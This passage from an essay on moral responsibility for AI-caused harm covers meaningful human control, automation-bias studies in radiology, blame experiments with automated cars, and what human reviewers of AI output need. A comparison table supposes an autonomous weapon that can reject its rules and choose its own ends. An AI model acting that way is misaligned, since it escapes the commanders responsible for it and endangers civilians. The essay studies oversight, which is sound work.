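The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the drone's engineers know that it is drawn to warm engines, but assume that officers will keep it away from roads. The major knows that others will hold her responsible, but she thinks the drone can recognise a lorry. Each has half of what tracing requires, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such cases leave a responsibility gap. They add that tracing is meant to put somebody in a position to prevent the harm, more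 than to find someone to blame afterwards.

The proposals to name a person do better on tracing than on tracking.

| Proposal | Does the system track human reasons? | Is there someone who meets the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank check | Not reliably, because the weapon can reject its rules and choose its own ends | Partly: the general accepts responsibility but may not understand the weapon |
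| Moral gambit | Better if the army follows the recommendations, but not when the weapon does something nobody foresaw | Yes, if the officer is well informed and accepts responsibility |
| Kiener's answerability | The proposal doesn't affect this | Not necessarily, since a person can take responsibility after the harm |
| Goetze's engineer | She can improve it, often only after a harm | Yes, if she already saw herself as responsible when she released the system |
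| Doctor who signs the report | Depends on the AI, though she can correct its result | Partly: she knows she is responsible but may not know the AI's weaknesses |

Naming someone can indirectly make a weapon or a diagnostic AI respond to better reasons, if that person refuses to release a system that responds to the wrong things. Naming them does not change the system by itself.

Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee that somebody is at fault for every harm. Suppose a hospital understands its AI thoroughly, accepts responsibility for it, and knows that the AI misses one tumour in ten. The AI could meet both conditions for meaningful control and still miss a tumour that nobody could reasonably have found.

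### How often do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A doctor who can correct an AI protects patients from its errors only if she notices them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, makes her less likely to notice them. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

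When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures don't measure how often radiologists miss errors in a hospital. The study used no real AI, and a hospital would presumably not keep one that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The higher percentages also include cases in which a correct suggestion may have helped. Diagnostic AI has improved since the study, which dates from 2023. But better AI could make people more likely to miss the errors that remain, because they have less reason to look for them.

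*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected readers more fully. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, these results are fairly uncertain. They also concern only false alarms, which an expert may find easier to dismiss than a missed tumour is to notice, because the AI has marked the spot to check.

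A doctor may also recognise that the AI is wrong and follow it anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw images together with an AI's estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong and the trainee had rated the image correctly, the trainee changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. Naming the doctor as the safeguard may therefore not prevent the harm, even when the doctor knows the right answer.

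AI can also make doctors more confident without making them look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

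Warnings may not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI improved performance overall but led readers into errors on hard cases. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use an AI and still be wrong to assume that its doctors will catch the AI's errors.

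Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Five radiology societies mention both tendencies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and note that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

In driving, most of the evidence concerns attention. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compared press reports of crashes between January 2015 and August 2025. Distraction accounted for 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of cars with low-level automation, and 9.8% in crashes of other vehicles. We would expect this if supervising a car is harder than driving it. But the comparison isn't an experiment. People who buy such cars may differ from other drivers, and when a car was steering itself, reporters may be more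 interested in whether the driver was looking at her phone.

Officers who approve targets may behave differently from radiologists, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them. Still, if staff spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender generated, as +972 Magazine's source claimed, they had far too little time to question the intelligence behind it.

### Oversight on paper

Governments have relied on human reviewers anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when a federal agency used high-risk AI. Washington State allowed agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

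Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and found two flaws. First, most of the research suggested that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame onto a low-level employee.

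Green's evidence predates the current generation of AI, and much of it concerns decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so it can't show how well a radiologist reviews scans in 2026. But the second flaw would arise with any AI if nobody had tested whether the reviewer catches its errors.

### How observers divide the blame

Elish drew on press coverage to show that people blame the operator. Psychologists have tested the same idea with invented crashes. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers, one who drove and one who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants read that the car had killed a pedestrian and rated each driver from 0 to 100.

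If only one driver had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both had failed to avoid the pedestrian, they blamed the human more. The table shows by how much in each of the five studies.

| Study | Participants rating shared human and machine control, or similar two-driver cars | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented crashes | 786 | 16.9 |
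| 2. Repeat of the first | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The machine also received less blame when it had a human partner. In the second study, participants gave the car an average of 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian when it was fully automated, but only 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise it. This supports Elish's claim that an operator can protect the technology from blame even if she doesn't make it safer.

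But the effect was smallest, at 2.6 points out of 100, in the study that best represents the American public. A difference that small would hardly make the driver a moral crumple zone by itself. The pattern appears in all five studies, so it probably isn't due to chance, but its size seems to depend a lot on who the participants are and how they learn about the crash.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people blame a driver less if she was less able to avoid the crash. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car that had driven itself for a long time suddenly told the driver to take over. She failed to, and the car crashed. In one story she had been paying attention. In the other four she had been distracted, for a few seconds or longer, either because she had chosen to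 do something else (such as look for a podcast) or because her mind had wandered.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control, yet they held her about 10 points more responsible than the attentive driver, and far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. Whether she had chosen the distraction made no clear difference.

Some of this blame is reasonable. A driver who spends several minutes reading the news has made herself unable to react, much as a drunk driver has, so her inability doesn't excuse her. It is harder to defend blaming a driver equally for starting to think about dinner, because long supervision makes people's minds wander, and the manufacturer knows this when it designs a car that needs a supervisor.

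*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) challenges the idea that people are biased against the human. It reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and they judged humans and machines alike. In these stories the human and the machine acted independently, whereas Awad and Levine's secondary driver was there to correct the first. The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that blame depends a lot on whether the human's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, as a named reviewer's is.

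In their third study, Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Kiener argues that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too, but people evidently don't assign blame that way. A company that names a reviewer may therefore draw some blame away from itself, even if it doesn't intend to.

### What a reviewer would need

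In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 reports on scans, and 20 of them contain a serious error. One doctor has enough time to review the reports properly, and another has to hurry.

| | Doctor with time | Hurried doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 50 hours | About 5.5 hours |
| Errors caught | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| Errors left | 8 | 16 |
| Reports signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |

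Both doctors have signed every report, so their signatures don't show which of them checked properly. If the hospital blames the signing doctor for every remaining error, the hurried doctor is blamed for twice as many as the other. A doctor who catches a share *c* of the 20 errors leaves 20 × (1 − *c*). A doctor with less control is therefore blamed for more errors, which illustrates Elish's objection.

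A named reviewer therefore needs enough time. The manager who allowed five and a half hours for a job that takes fifty is responsible for much of the increase from eight errors to sixteen. The hurried doctor would be at fault for errors she could have caught in 20 seconds, and perhaps for saying nothing about the schedule.

She also needs to know where the AI makes errors. Suppose tests have shown that 15 of the 20 errors occur in 100 reports on patients who have had chest surgery. If the hurried doctor knew this, she could spend five hours on those 100 reports, three minutes on each. At a catch rate of 60%, she would find nine errors instead of four. But she shouldn't then sign the other 900 reports as though she had reviewed them.

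A commander in war has more to consider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who thinks a general would have to consider a weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take control of it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it. They think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

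Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. Suppose the doctor with time finds her 12 errors but can only recommend corrections, and a manager who is worried about delays ignores half of them. Fourteen errors then reach patients, including the eight she missed. She also needs to be able to reject the whole batch. If she knows that she usually catches 60% of errors, she can estimate from the 12 she found that there were probably about 20, and that about eight remain. She may reasonably think that eight is too many, and correcting the errors she found won't remove the others.

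The hospital could learn her catch rate by secretly adding reports with known errors and counting how many she finds. It should also count how often she changes reports that were correct. If she wrongly changed 2% of the 980 correct reports, she would add about 20 new errors to the eight she missed, and patients would be worse off than with no review at all.

The hospital, not the reviewer, is responsible for most of these arrangements. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This process would be slow, and a hospital might need a simpler one. But it would expose a 20-second review in time for the hospital to change it before a patient was harmed.

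### Does she need control in order to answer?

Kiener could reply that all this concerns blame. The lorry driver couldn't have avoided the child, but on Kiener's view he still owes the parents an answer. The hurried doctor may likewise owe one to a patient whose tumour she missed, even if nobody could have found it in 20 seconds.

Her answer could even work against the moral crumple zone. She might tell the patient that she had 20 seconds for his scan, and that in March she had asked for more time and her manager had refused. He would then know to question the manager. If the hospital had blamed her and closed the case, he might never have learned about the refusal.

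This reply seems right, but it has limits. Strict answerability requires a person to have contributed to the harm, so someone who could have made no difference at all may not owe an answer. Suppose the hospital asks a doctor to sign the reports after it has already sent them to patients. She has contributed nothing to the missed tumour, and she would be in much the same position as the retired teacher who offered to answer for the taxi. (She may have to explain why she signed.)

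Like the taxi's engineer, the doctor can't answer well without the records, permission to speak and some power to keep the harm from happening again. If she has no say over the schedule, someone who does, such as the manager, should answer alongside her.

Participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiments blamed the distracted driver even though they knew she was less able to avoid the crash. Similarly, a patient may hear the doctor explain that she had only 20 seconds and still conclude that she shouldn't have signed. He might be right if she was free to refuse. If she would have lost her job for refusing, the hospital should say so when it asks her to speak to him.
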